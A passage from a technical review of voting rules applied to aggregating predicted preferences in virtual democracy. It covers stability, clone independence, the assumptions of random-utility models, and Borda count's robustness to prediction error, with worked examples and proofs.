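4. Adding up the longer rankings gives some ranking of the shorter list with b above a a strictly higher probability than its partner. This contradicts step 2.

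By Lemma 4.19, the winners under a strongly swap-dominance efficient rule are exactly the options at the top of the dominance order. The top options win because the rule is efficient, and any option below them loses because a top option dominates it but not vice versa.

Stability follows because the same order applies to every list. If a top option of A is still on B, it is at the top of B too. Any other top option of B must be tied with it, so that option was also at the top of A.

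The PL model with strengths 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c illustrates the theorem. Borda count ranks a first, b second and c third, and removing one option changes the scores but not the order of the other two. Without c, a's score falls from 1.35 to 0.6, which is still above b's 0.4. Without a, b scores 0.67 and c scores 0.33.

### Plurality is stable with these models too

Theorem 4.12 is stated only for Borda count and Copeland's rule, but plurality is also stable with an exact TM or PL model, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer those two rules to plurality. If μ_a is strictly greater than μ_b, the factors in the previous section are strictly greater than 1 for any two different utilities, so a is strictly more likely to draw the higher one and b the lower one than the reverse. Every ranking with a above b is then strictly more probable than its partner.

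If μ_a > μ_b, each ranking with a first is more probable than its partner with b first, so a has strictly more first places, and the equal shares that caused the tie in the plurality example are impossible. If μ_a = μ_b, they have equal shares by symmetry. Plurality therefore chooses exactly the options with the highest μ from every list, as Borda count does. Every other positional scoring rule does the same, including the one that counts last places, unless it gives every position on some list the same number of points.

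Some rules that pick an option with the highest μ are still unstable. In the PL example, a and b tie under Bucklin's rule when all three options are present, but when c is removed, a has 60% of first places and wins alone. Versions of the rule that break such ties avoid this particular failure.

Borda count and Copeland's rule have an advantage over plurality only in the wider class of processes that Theorem 4.20 covers, where some swapped rankings may be equally probable even though the options aren't equivalent. The advantage is small because plurality is swap-dominance efficient, so the options at the top of the order of dominance always win, and it can fail only by adding a tied winner. In the example above, moving even 1% of the voters from b, a, c to a, b, c would break the tie, and plurality would choose a from both lists.

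Copeland's rule is stable in more cases than Borda count. Fioravanti and colleagues point out that in a consistent process, removing options never changes the result between two remaining ones. Copeland's rule is therefore stable whenever the majority preferences form a single order, possibly with ties, even when swap-dominance fails. The 11 voters meet this weaker condition, since majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. Copeland's rule picks a with or without c, while Borda count picks b from all three options but a when c is removed.

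### What stability gives a system with changing options

Stability makes the order of some operations irrelevant. A car's software can remove illegal manoeuvres before or after ranking the options and will make the same choice. If the recipient a charity picks can't accept a donation, the next one in the ranking is the one that would have won if the first had never been listed. A system can also divide 300 options into 30 batches of ten, choose among the winners of each batch, and get the same result as choosing from all 300 at once. Brandt and Harrenstein call this last property path independence, and stability implies it.

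Stability also limits the influence of whoever chooses the options. If a wins among a and b, adding c can make c the winner but cannot make b win. Without stability, someone who prefers b could look for a harmless-looking option to add that makes b win.

Stability doesn't cover every kind of consistency between decisions. Fioravanti and colleagues give the example of a car with nobody in front of it, which should make the same choice between going straight and swerving whether it carries three passengers or two. The definition doesn't apply here because changing the number of passengers changes the features of the options, not the list of options. Stability also doesn't guarantee good choices, since a rule that ignores the voters and always picks the alphabetically first option is stable.

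There are also good reasons to let a choice depend on which options are available. In Sen's example, which Brandt and Harrenstein repeat, a modest person won't take the largest piece of cake, so the piece they take depends on what the other pieces are. People may also find it acceptable to hit one pedestrian to save two others, but not if the car could hit an empty parked car instead. In the TM and PL models, an option's μ depends only on its own features, so they can't represent such a judgement unless the designers add features that describe the alternatives. If people do judge this way, the stability might reflect a limitation of the model more than consistency in people's views.

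### Adding near-duplicates

Borda count is most at risk of instability when someone can easily add options. If someone adds a new option z, each existing option gains a point from every voter who ranks it above z. The gap between two options a and b therefore changes only because of voters who rank z between them. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) uses this argument to work out how copying one option affects two others.

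With the 11 voters, a beats b by 6 points to 5 when c is left out. Three voters rank b, c, a and none rank a, c, b, so adding c shifts the gap by three points in b's favor, and b wins by 14 to 12. Adding a copy of c that every voter ranks next to c more than doubles b's lead, to 23 to 18, even though the copy can't win.

Copies of b itself can help b even more. Voting theorists call options **clones** if no voter ranks another option between them, and a rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one doesn't change the outcome, except perhaps which of the clones wins. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) describes Borda count as "clone-positive" because having clones raises an option's chances. Plurality is "clone-negative" because clones split first-place votes.

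Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer a to b, so a wins. Someone then adds b′, a slightly worse version of b that every voter ranks directly below b.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | a | b | b′ |
| 40 | b | b′ | a |

Now b wins with 140 points, while a has 120 and b′ has 40. With k such copies, b beats a if (1 − p)(k + 1) is greater than p, where p is the share of voters who prefer a. Even if 90% of voters prefer a, nine copies are enough to make b win. The copies help b because every voter ranks b above them. If each voter ordered b and b′ at random, a would still win, with an expected 120 points against 90 each for b and b′.

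The profile with the options x, u, v, y and w has this structure too. All voters rank u and v directly below x, so x, u and v are clones, and x wins among the five options only because u and v are included. Such clones are easy to create in some applications. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) mentions votes on drafts of a text, where anyone can submit a slightly different draft, and rankings of AI systems, where a developer can enter a second version with minor changes.

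With an exact TM or PL model, copies cannot change the winner in this way. Adding z changes a's lead over b by the probability of the order a, z, b minus the probability of b, z, a. If μ_a exceeds μ_b, swap-dominance makes this difference positive, so every new option increases a's lead. In the PL example, a leads b by 0.20 points without c. The order a, c, b has probability 10/60 and b, c, a has probability 5/60, so adding c raises the lead to 0.28.

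This protection arises partly because the PL model doesn't account for copies. Suppose a has strength 3, while b and an exact copy of b each have strength 2. The model predicts that 34% of voters will rank a between b and its copy, because it draws a separate noise term for each option. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how far two options are from being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. Averaged over all pairs of m options, this share is always (m − 2)/m, or 33% for three options. By this measure, the PL model treats b and its copy as no more alike than an average pair, whereas real voters would probably rank them together.

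Changing the voting rule only partly solves the problem. Instant-runoff voting is independent of perfect clones, and so are Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, which both use the margins of head-to-head victories. But Delemazure proves that with four or more options, none of the three is independent of approximate clones in general, however few voters separate them. In Delemazure's data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure-skating judges, removing one of two similar candidates changed the outcome less often the closer the two were to being perfect clones, especially under these three rules.

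Designers who want to keep Borda count with separate voter models can merge near-duplicates before each vote. They can also score every option by its average support against a fixed reference list, whatever options are available. Each option then has a fixed score, so the choices are stable and new copies don't affect them. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the choice now depends on preferences about options that aren't available. That dependence can also make the choice go against a majority. With a, b and c as the reference list, the 11 voters would get b even when only a and b were available, although 6 of them prefer a.

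## What the guarantees require of the Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models

The results on agreement and stability assume that the options' utilities are independent of one another, that they all have the same variance or scale, and that one model describes the whole electorate. A merged TM model meets all three assumptions by design, but the mean profile of many different voters usually doesn't. When it doesn't, Borda count and Copeland's rule can choose different options, even if a TM model fits every individual voter perfectly.

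### A density ratio that rises with utility

The assumptions matter because of one comparison in the proof of swap-dominance. For any two values u₁ > u₂, option a must be at least as likely to draw u₁ while b draws u₂ as the other way round. If the utilities are independent and have densities p_a and p_b, this means

p_a(u₁) p_b(u₂) ≥ p_a(u₂) p_b(u₁).

Dividing both sides by p_b(u₁) p_b(u₂) turns this into the condition that the ratio p_a(u)/p_b(u) never falls as u rises, which statisticians call a monotone likelihood ratio. In the TM model, the ratio is proportional to e^(2u(μ_a − μ_b)), which rises with u whenever μ_a is larger than μ_b. In the PL model, it is proportional to exp(−e^(−u/γ)(s_a − s_b)), which rises with u whenever a is the stronger option.

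Swap-dominance requires more than a higher mean, because it also covers rankings in which a and b both finish ahead of several strong options or both behind several weak ones. Such rankings usually come from extreme draws, so the ratio has to keep rising in the tails.

If all the options have noise of the same shape, the ratio rises for every pair exactly when the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Gumbel densities are log-concave. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia prove that log-concave noise also makes the log-likelihood concave, so it helps with both fitting and voting. They list the Cauchy distribution among their examples, but its tails are too heavy for its density to be log-concave. With Cauchy noise of equal scale and locations of 1 for a and 0 for b, the ratio peaks at a utility of about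 1.6 and then falls. If a and b both finish ahead of ten much stronger options, b is slightly more likely than a to come first. So independent noise of equal scale doesn't always guarantee swap-dominance.

### Other distributions that qualify

Fioravanti and colleagues extend the argument to the exponential family, a large class of distributions whose densities have the form

p(u) = exp(η(μ) T(u) − A(μ) + B(u)).

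Here μ is the option's parameter, and η, T, A and B are functions that define the distribution. In the ratio of two such densities, B cancels and A contributes only a constant factor, so the ratio is proportional to exp((η(μ_a) − η(μ_b)) T(u)). If T increases with u, the option with the larger η(μ) swap-dominates the other.

The condition on T matters because the same density can be written with T either increasing or decreasing in u. For the Gumbel distribution, one can choose η = e^(μ/γ) and T = −e^(−u/γ), or move the minus sign from T to η. In the second version, T decreases as u increases, so the option with the smaller η is dominant. The table uses an increasing T throughout.

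| Distribution | T(u) | η | Dominant option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1/2 | u | 2μ | higher mean μ |
| Gumbel, fixed scale γ | −e^(−u/γ) | e^(μ/γ) | higher location μ |
| Poisson | u | log λ | higher mean λ |
| Gamma, fixed shape | u | −λ | lower rate λ |
| Binomial, fixed number of trials | u | log(p/(1−p)) | higher success probability p |
| Negative binomial (failures before a fixed number of successes) | u | log(1−p) | lower success probability p |

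In every row, the dominant option has the higher average utility. The direction reverses for the gamma and negative binomial distributions only because a larger parameter lowers the average.

Poisson, binomial and negative binomial utilities are whole numbers, so two options often tie. If a and b have Poisson utilities with means 1.1 and 1, a draws the higher value 38% of the time and b 32%, and they tie 30% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues allow a fixed tie-breaking scheme such as alphabetical order. If that scheme favours b, b ranks above a 62% of the time and the guarantee fails. Breaking ties at random preserves the guarantee. With continuous distributions such as the normal, ties have probability zero.

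### Two weaker forms of dominance

Swap-dominance implies two weaker conditions, a pairwise majority and position dominance. Fioravanti and colleagues also ask what each condition can guarantee without the other.

Position dominance suits positional scoring rules. Let s_k(a) be the number of voters who rank a among their top k, so that a position-dominates b if s_k(a) is at least s_k(b) for every k. Let α_k be the points for position k. Apart from a constant that is the same for every option, a's total score is

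(α_1 − α_2) s_1(a) + (α_2 − α_3) s_2(a) + … + (α_(m−1) − α_m) s_(m−1)(a).

None of the differences in brackets is negative, so an option that position-dominates another can't score lower. In Borda count each difference is 1, so the score is the sum of the s_k. If each position earns strictly more points than the next, an option that position-dominates another without being dominated in return scores strictly more.

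Majority dominance is harder to respect. Suppose three voters rank five options as a > b > c > d > e, e > d > a > c > b, and b > c > d > e > a. Most voters prefer a to b, so a rule that respects majority dominance may not choose b without a. But b beats c, d and e, while a loses to d and e, so Copeland's rule chooses b alone. Dodgson's rule also chooses b alone, because it picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots to beat every other option. Option b needs one swap, and every other option needs at least two. Fioravanti and colleagues find that the Schwartz rule does respect majority dominance. In their version, it chooses the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Here that group contains all five options, so the rule doesn't narrow the choice.

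The difficulty disappears if the majorities form a single order. Maximin and the rules of Kemeny, Dodgson, Young, Nanson, Black and Schwartz then all choose exactly the unbeaten options. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that, in this case, choosing these options is equivalent to meeting the strict version of majority efficiency. All these rules are then stable, like Copeland's rule.

Each condition makes the rules in its own family agree, but the two families can disagree with each other. Fioravanti and colleagues show this with the earlier profile of 11 voters, in which 4 voters rank the options abc, 2 bac, 3 bca and 2 cab. The pairwise majorities give the order a, b, c, so all the majority rules just listed choose a. Position dominance gives the order b, a, c, so b wins under every positional rule whose points strictly decrease from each rank to the next.

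Position dominance can also change when an option is removed. If half of the voters rank the options a, b, c and half rank them b, c, a, then b dominates a, because they have equal first places but b is in every voter's top two and a is in only half of them. Without c, they are tied. Fioravanti and colleagues' stability theorem for positional rules therefore requires an order of position dominance that stays the same on every list. This is a strong requirement, because position dominance on a list of two options is the same as majority preference, so the order has to match the majority order. Their theorem thus covers Borda count only where it makes the same choice as Copeland's rule.

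The extension still covers some profiles that the original theorems don't. In the earlier profile, where one voter each ranks the alternatives a, c, b; a, b, c; and c, b, a, swap-dominance isn't transitive. But majorities and positions both give the order a, c, b on every list, so Borda count and Copeland's rule both choose a and are stable.

### Unequal variances

Equal variance is a strong assumption about an electorate, since it implies that opinions are equally divided about every option. Suppose instead that three options have independent normal utilities, where option i has mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and the standard deviations differ. Option a then beats option b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)).

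| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Support against a | Support against b | Support against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | – | 51% | 63% | 1.14 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 49% | – | 90% | 1.39 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 37% | 10% | – | 0.47 |

Copeland's rule picks a, which beats b and c. Borda count picks b, because b loses only narrowly to a and beats c by a much larger margin than a does. Removing c makes a win under Borda count too, so stability also fails.

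Option a is divisive. About 51% of voters rank it first and 37% rank it last, while only 6% rank b last. The ratio of the densities, p_a(u)/p_b(u), shows the same pattern. The next table gives this ratio for these standard deviations and for a TM model with the same means.

| Utility u | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances of 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Standard deviations 3 and 0.5 | 182 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 903 |

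The ratio rises slowly throughout when the variances are equal, but when they are unequal it falls and then rises, because a is far more likely than b to have a very low or very high utility. Swap-dominance therefore fails. A majority prefers a to b, but when c comes first, b comes second about nine times as often as a does. The exponential-family lemma doesn't apply because the squared terms in the two densities no longer cancel.

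Designers can check for unequal variances using pairwise data alone. In the TM model, a's support against b and b's support against c determine a's support against c, because the gap in mean utility between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. In this example, the first two figures are 51% and 90%, so the third should be about 90%. It is actually 63%, and no choice of means fits all three figures.

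### Correlated utilities

Independence fails when voters who like one option tend to like another. Let a, b and b′ have normal utilities with means 0.2, 0 and −0.3 and variance 1/2, as in the TM model, but let the utilities of b and b′ have a correlation of 0.95. Options b and b′ might be two food pantries in the same neighbourhood.

| Option | Borda score, independent utilities | Borda score, b and b′ correlated |
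|---|---|---|
| a | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| b | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| b′ | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The correlation changes the winner from a to b. Nearly all voters judge b and b′ similarly, so most of them prefer b, which is slightly better, and b's support against b′ rises from 62% to 91%. Support for a against each of the other two stays the same. The proof of swap-dominance fails because the comparison between a and b now depends on the utility of b′. When the utility of b′ is high, the utility of b is probably high too.

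Correlation also affects how often each alternative is ranked first. The PL model follows Luce's choice axiom, under which the presence or absence of other objects doesn't affect the choice of one object over another (*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model*, 2023). If a and b are equally strong, adding an exact copy of b lowers a's share of first places from one half to one third under the model. But if voters judge the copies alike, a should keep its half, and b and its copy should split the other half.

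When utilities depend on features, differences between voters make the utilities correlated and their variances unequal. Suppose the voters' weight vectors follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1 for each weight, as in the simulation of Noothigattu and colleagues. For a randomly drawn voter, the utility of option x is normal with mean m·x and variance |x|² + 1/2, and the utilities of x and y have covariance x·y. Voters therefore disagree most about options with extreme features, and options with similar features have correlated utilities. This is why Borda count can differ from the averaged model even when voters' weights are normally distributed.

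A model with jointly normal utilities and any covariances is usually called multinomial probit (*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, 2018). Majority-based rules keep their guarantee in this wider class. The difference between two jointly normal utilities is normal, so more than half of voters prefer a to b exactly when a has the higher mean, whatever the variances and correlations. Majority preferences therefore form no cycles. Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule choose the options with the highest mean and are stable, while Borda count may choose a different option. This favours Copeland's rule only if designers would rather have the majority's choice than an option that fewer people rank last.

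### Many voters instead of one model

The assumption of a single model matters most, because without it the majorities lose their guarantee too. The mean profile of N voters is a mixture of N models with a share of 1/N each, and a mixture of TM models can come arbitrarily close to any profile. The mixture that does this has one TM model for each ranking in the profile, with widely spaced means in the order of that ranking and the same share as the ranking. If the means are 6, 3 and 0, the model produces its own ranking at least 99.7% of the time, and wider gaps bring this closer to 100%.

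A mixture of four such models with shares of 4/11, 2/11, 3/11 and 2/11 reproduces the profile on which majorities and positions disagree. A mixture of three models with equal shares can produce a majority cycle. Each component satisfies every assumption of the theorems, but the mixture lacks the order of dominance that the theorems require.

Computing utilities from features doesn't prevent this. With d features, every possible ranking of up to d + 1 options has a weight vector that produces it, unless the options' features are linearly related. A model with 22 independent features can therefore rank ten options in any order, depending on the voter's weights.

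Noise in the voters' choices can bring the rules back into agreement. Suppose the gaps between neighbouring options in the mixture for the 11 voters are smaller than about 1.1 instead of 3, so that a voter puts neighbouring options in their usual order less than 86% of the time. The majority for a then disappears, and Copeland's rule picks b, as Borda count does. This happens because the six voters who favour a have it only one place above b, so noise often reverses their preference. Three of the five voters who favour b have it two places above a, so noise reverses their preference less often. Whether the choice of rule matters therefore depends on how consistent voters are as well as on how much they disagree.

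### How well the models fit people

In rankings of food, variance differs clearly between items. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* analysed how 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten types of sushi. The PL model could not match the share of people who preferred one type to another, but a normal model with a separate variance for each type matched these shares closely. The normal model has only 20 parameters, so overfitting doesn't explain the improvement. Sea urchin, which some people love and others find disgusting, had the largest variance, and tuna roll had the smallest.

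Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia compared the same two models on small samples of the sushi data and on an election with 280 voters and 15 candidates. The differences were too noisy to interpret with 10 rankings, but with 50 the normal model predicted 100 other votes significantly better. Its log-likelihood on these votes was higher by about 40 for sushi and 87 for the election, so on average it made each sushi ranking about 1.5 times as probable as the PL model did, and each election ballot about 2.4 times. The comparison changed both the shape of the noise and the variances, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Neither model allows for correlation, so neither could represent, for example, a general liking for tuna that might lead some people to rank fatty tuna, lean tuna and tuna roll all highly.

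Equal variance seems more plausible when a question has a correct answer. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* also analysed rankings that Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) collected for *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*. People ranked sliding puzzles by their distance from the solution and pictures by the number of dots in them, which gave 3,200 rankings of each kind. The estimated variances were more uniform than for sushi. Virtual democracy deals with people who hold different values. Their disagreements are more like differences of taste in sushi than errors in judging the number of dots, so the sushi data are probably the better guide.

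The best evidence on moral choices concerns the formula for utility. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15.2 million Moral Machine answers about dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides. Their main choice model gave each of the 20 types of character a fixed value, added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They compared it with a neural network that could combine the same information freely. The choice model predicted held-out answers better on small samples, but its accuracy hardly changed as the sample grew, while the network improved and eventually overtook it.

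The result means that people's choices contain regularities that a sum of fixed values misses. Agrawal and colleagues identified one of these, an age of responsibility, and confirmed it in a separate experiment. Adding features for the dimensions on which groups of characters can differ, such as age and sex, closed much of the gap between the choice model and the network. But these models all pool everybody's answers, so the study doesn't show how well a linear model fits an individual. With about 14 answers per voter, the small-sample result is more relevant, and it favours simple models.

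Individuals may also decide by rules that a weighted sum represents badly. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who decide which patient should get a kidney by asking only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A linear model would give a fourth dependent as much weight as the first. Other people tally, counting the features that favour each patient and choosing the patient with more. Cousins and colleagues replaced the linear formula with models that first transform each feature by a learned rule and then combine the results. These models predicted people's kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models.

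### What richer models give up

The theorems still hold when utilities are nonlinear. Agreement and stability depend on each option's μ, not on how it is computed, so a TM or PL model that computes μ with thresholds or even a neural network still has a single order of dominance. So do the models of Cousins and colleagues when they combine the transformed features with the Bradley–Terry formula, because each option still has one utility.

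Nonlinear utilities make the voters' models harder to merge. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that richer utilities would need new methods for learning and summarisation. Their proof that the averaged model minimises the divergence works for one option at a time, so the mean of the voters' utilities would still minimise it. With linear utilities, designers can compute this mean for every option by averaging each of the 23 weights across voters. With a different nonlinear function for each voter, they would have to evaluate all the functions for each option or train another model to approximate their mean. The log-likelihood may also have several peaks, so fitting may not find the best model.

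Separate variances make the model harder to fit, and Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia note that their method is no longer guaranteed to find the best fit once the variances are free. The sushi model also estimates each type's variance from thousands of complete rankings. A car or a charity has to choose among options that nobody has ranked before, so it would need a formula that predicts an option's variance from its features. Even then, the theorem would cover the majority rules but not Borda count. Mixtures can represent almost any disagreement, but they lose the guarantee for both families.

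Some ways of choosing don't fit any random-utility model. Suppose a voter compares options by counting the features on which each is better, and the options score a = (3, 1, 2), b = (2, 3, 1) and c = (1, 2, 3) on three features. The voter prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each time by two features to one. If the voter first reduces each feature to yes or no, tallying becomes an equal-weight sum and the cycle can't occur. A voter with cyclic preferences has no ranking, but a model can still predict each pairwise choice. Since Borda scores need only the pairwise probabilities, designers can include this voter in a Borda count without inventing a ranking. With more than two options, plurality and other positional rules besides Borda can't be computed from pairwise probabilities alone.

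## Robustness: Borda count when the votes are predicted with error

The results on agreement and stability take the predicted votes as given, but predictions contain errors. Noothigattu and colleagues used a simulation, where the true preferences are known, to measure how often these errors change the winner.

### How often estimated models find the right winner

The simulation had 20 voters, each with a true TM model with ten weights. Each voter compared random pairs of options, and Noothigattu and colleagues estimated the weights from the answers. For each of 100 decisions among five options, they applied Borda count to the mean profile with the true weights and again with the estimated ones. Averaged over 50 runs, the two winners matched in 84.3% of decisions with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100. In an appendix, they change one setting at a time.

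| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 5 options, 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of features reduces accuracy the most, because the same answers have to determine twice as many weights. With twice the features and 30 comparisons, the estimated models pick the wrong winner one time in four.

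Doubling the number of voters cuts the error rate by about a third, from 15.7% to 10.7% with 30 comparisons and from 7.6% to 5.1% with 100. Each model is fitted only to its own voter's answers, so the estimation errors are independent and partly cancel out when Borda count adds up the votes. The error in an average of independent quantities shrinks by a factor of √2 when their number doubles. If the share of decisions close enough to be reversed shrinks in proportion, the error rate should fall by 29%, close to the observed drop.

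Real voters are harder to predict than these simulated ones. The fitted models had the same form as the models that generated the answers, so no error came from missing features or non-linear preferences. The simulated voters also contradicted their own utilities in only about 6% of their answers, because the typical utility gap between two options was about five times the noise in a comparison.

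Asking more people can reduce the error in Borda scores more than asking each person more questions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on this error when the scores are computed directly from a sample of users' comparisons, without preference models. The main term of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of users. More comparisons per user help only up to about 1/μ², where μ is the share of the rarest option in the questions. If the questions draw equally on ten options, μ is 0.1 and the limit is about 100 comparisons per user. Further answers from the same people don't show how other people would answer. The error from sampling people disappears when every eligible voter takes part, as in a small group of stakeholders.

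### Prediction errors as a Mallows draw

To find out which voting rules are robust in general, Kahng and colleagues needed a model of the prediction errors. They assume that each voter has a true ranking σ* of the available options, and that the system predicts a ranking σ drawn at random from the **Mallows model** around it:

P(σ) = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z.

Here d(σ, σ*) is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and each additional misordered pair multiplies the probability by φ. If φ is close to 0, the prediction is almost always exactly right. If φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

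Suppose a voter's true ranking is a, b, c and φ is 0.5. The correct ranking has probability 8/21. The two rankings with one misordered pair have probability 4/21 each, the two with two misordered pairs have 2/21 each, and the complete reversal has 1/21. The prediction puts a above b with probability 14/21, or 67%, and a above c with probability 16/21, or 76%. Options further apart in the true ranking are less likely to be predicted in the wrong order. For adjacent options, the probability of the correct order is always 1/(1 + φ).

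Researchers usually apply the Mallows model to voters who all try to identify one correct ranking, and Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that it fits such data poorly. They instead use its noise to represent the learning system's mistakes, so voters can have completely opposed true rankings. They consider the model a natural choice because it counts errors in pairwise comparisons, which are also what the system learns from and what designers test it on.

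### From measured accuracy to the noise parameter

Designers can't observe φ, but they can measure the accuracy q, the share of pairwise choices that the models predict correctly. In the food-donation project, q was about 0.9. The simplest conversion, q = 1/(1 + φ), makes errors look far too unlikely. It gives φ = 0.11, and with that value the system would misorder two options 30 places apart with a probability of less than one in 10²⁶.

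Kahng and colleagues therefore add a parameter κ. They assume that every comparison used to measure accuracy was between a voter's favourite option and the option in position κ. Their Lemma 3 gives the accuracy on such pairs:

q = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

With φ = 0.5 and κ = 3, the equation gives 76%, as in the example above. It has no simple solution for φ, but Lemma 4 gives the upper bound ((1 − q)/q)^(1/(2κ−1)). The table shows what an accuracy of 90% implies for different values of κ.

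| κ | φ | Upper bound from Lemma 4 | Accuracy on neighbouring options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 58% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 53% |

A model with a given measured accuracy may predict preferences between neighbouring options very well or hardly better than a coin toss, depending on how easy the test questions were. Kahng and colleagues say their assumption about κ isn't meant to be realistic, since real test questions involve pairs at many different distances. They use it to get a result that holds for every κ, so designers don't need to know the right value.

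### Why a large gap in Borda scores survives

Theorem 1 applies when option x's average Borda score per voter exceeds option y's by at least 2s on the true votes. For any accuracy q above one half and any ε > 0, there is a constant T, depending only on q and ε, such that if s is at least Tκ log κ, x is also ahead of y on the predicted votes with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. The probability of a reversal therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

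The proof has four steps.

1. In a single voter's predicted ranking, an option moves s or more places in a given direction with probability at most φ^s/(1 − φ). Long moves are rare because an option has to pass every option in between.
2. For x's average score to fall by s, the voters' individual losses must add up to at least ns places. The errors are independent, so the probability of any particular division of these losses among the voters is a product of small numbers. Adding up over all possible divisions gives a total of at most (2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) × φ^s/(1 − φ))ⁿ.
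3. If x leads by 2s, y can catch up only if x loses at least s or y gains at least s. The probability of a reversal is therefore at most twice the bound in step 2.
4. As s grows, φ^s falls exponentially while the other factor grows only linearly. A large enough s therefore makes the expression in brackets as small as desired, and Lemma 4 translates "large enough" into a condition on q and κ.

The bound is very loose for an electorate of ordinary size. With 100 voters, 40 options and φ = 0.7, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing if the average scores differ by 32 points. At 33 points, it limits the probability of a reversal to less than 1 in 50,000. But the largest possible difference is 39 points, so the guarantee covers only pairs on which the voters almost all agree. The theorem describes what happens as electorates and lists of options grow, and is of little use for estimating how many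 close decisions a particular system will get wrong.

### How noise reverses a majority

Theorem 2 shows that prediction error can change the output of any pairwise-majority consistent rule, which is a rule that always returns the majority ranking if there is one. Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule all have this property. For any level of noise and any list of three or more options, Kahng and colleagues construct true votes with clear majorities that form a single ranking. With enough voters, the majorities in the predicted votes almost certainly form a different ranking, and these rules return that ranking instead.

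The construction uses two groups of voters. Here is a version with five options.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | x* | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
| 40% | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x* |

On the true votes, 60% of voters prefer x* to each of the other options, so every pairwise-majority consistent rule puts it first. Suppose the system predicts the votes with φ = 0.3. The prediction reverses x* and x1 for 23% of voters in the larger group, where the two are neighbours, but for only 2% in the smaller group, where they are four places apart. The predicted support for x* against x1 is therefore 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 47%, and x1 takes first place.

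Adding voters makes this mistake more likely. x1 gets a predicted majority against x* about 77% of the time with 100 voters and 99.7% of the time with 1,000. The errors are independent, but they don't cancel out, because they reverse narrow preferences more often than wide ones. The same happened in the earlier example with 11 voters, where noise turned a majority for a into a majority for b.

Borda count picks x1 from the predicted votes too, with an expected 3.13 points per voter against 2.32 for x*. It also picks x1 from the true votes, by 3.4 points to 2.4, so a designer who thinks x* should win because most voters prefer it would get the wrong option from Borda count even with perfect predictions. Theorem 1 establishes only that Borda count tends to pick the same option from the predicted votes as from the true votes. Like stability, robustness is a reason to choose a rule only if the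 option it picks from the true votes is acceptable.

However, Borda count's robustness in this example isn't due only to its favoring x1. The table shows how large the first group must be for x* to finish ahead of x1 in a large electorate with φ = 0.3.

| Rule | Share needed on true votes | Share needed on predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 50% | 64% |
| Plurality | 50% | 59% |
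| Borda count | 80% | 81% |

A majority of up to 64% for x* disappears in the predicted votes. Borda count gives the wrong order only if the first group's share is between 80% and about 81%. Noise pulls the scores of all options towards the middle, but it affects x* and x1 similarly enough that the point at which they tie hardly moves. Plurality does worse because it counts only first places, which often change because of errors between neighbouring options at the top. Kahng and colleagues expect Theorem 1 to extend to positional scoring rules that give fewer points for each lower position, which excludes plurality.

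Theorem 2 doesn't show how often such reversals occur. It relies on a majority that ranks the two alternatives close together and a minority that ranks them far apart. If the first group had also placed x* four places above x1, the noise would have preserved the majority. How common this pattern is depends on the electorate, and Kahng and colleagues don't test the majority-based rules on real votes.

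### The simulations with 100 voters

Because the theorem is loose, simulations give a better idea of how Borda count performs with a moderate number of voters. Kahng and colleagues simulated 100 voters and 40 options. They drew each voter's true ranking from a Mallows model, which was centred on a base ranking with probability p and on its reverse otherwise. They then repeatedly generated predicted votes and recorded how often Borda count reversed each pair of options, grouping the pairs by the difference between the two options' average true scores.

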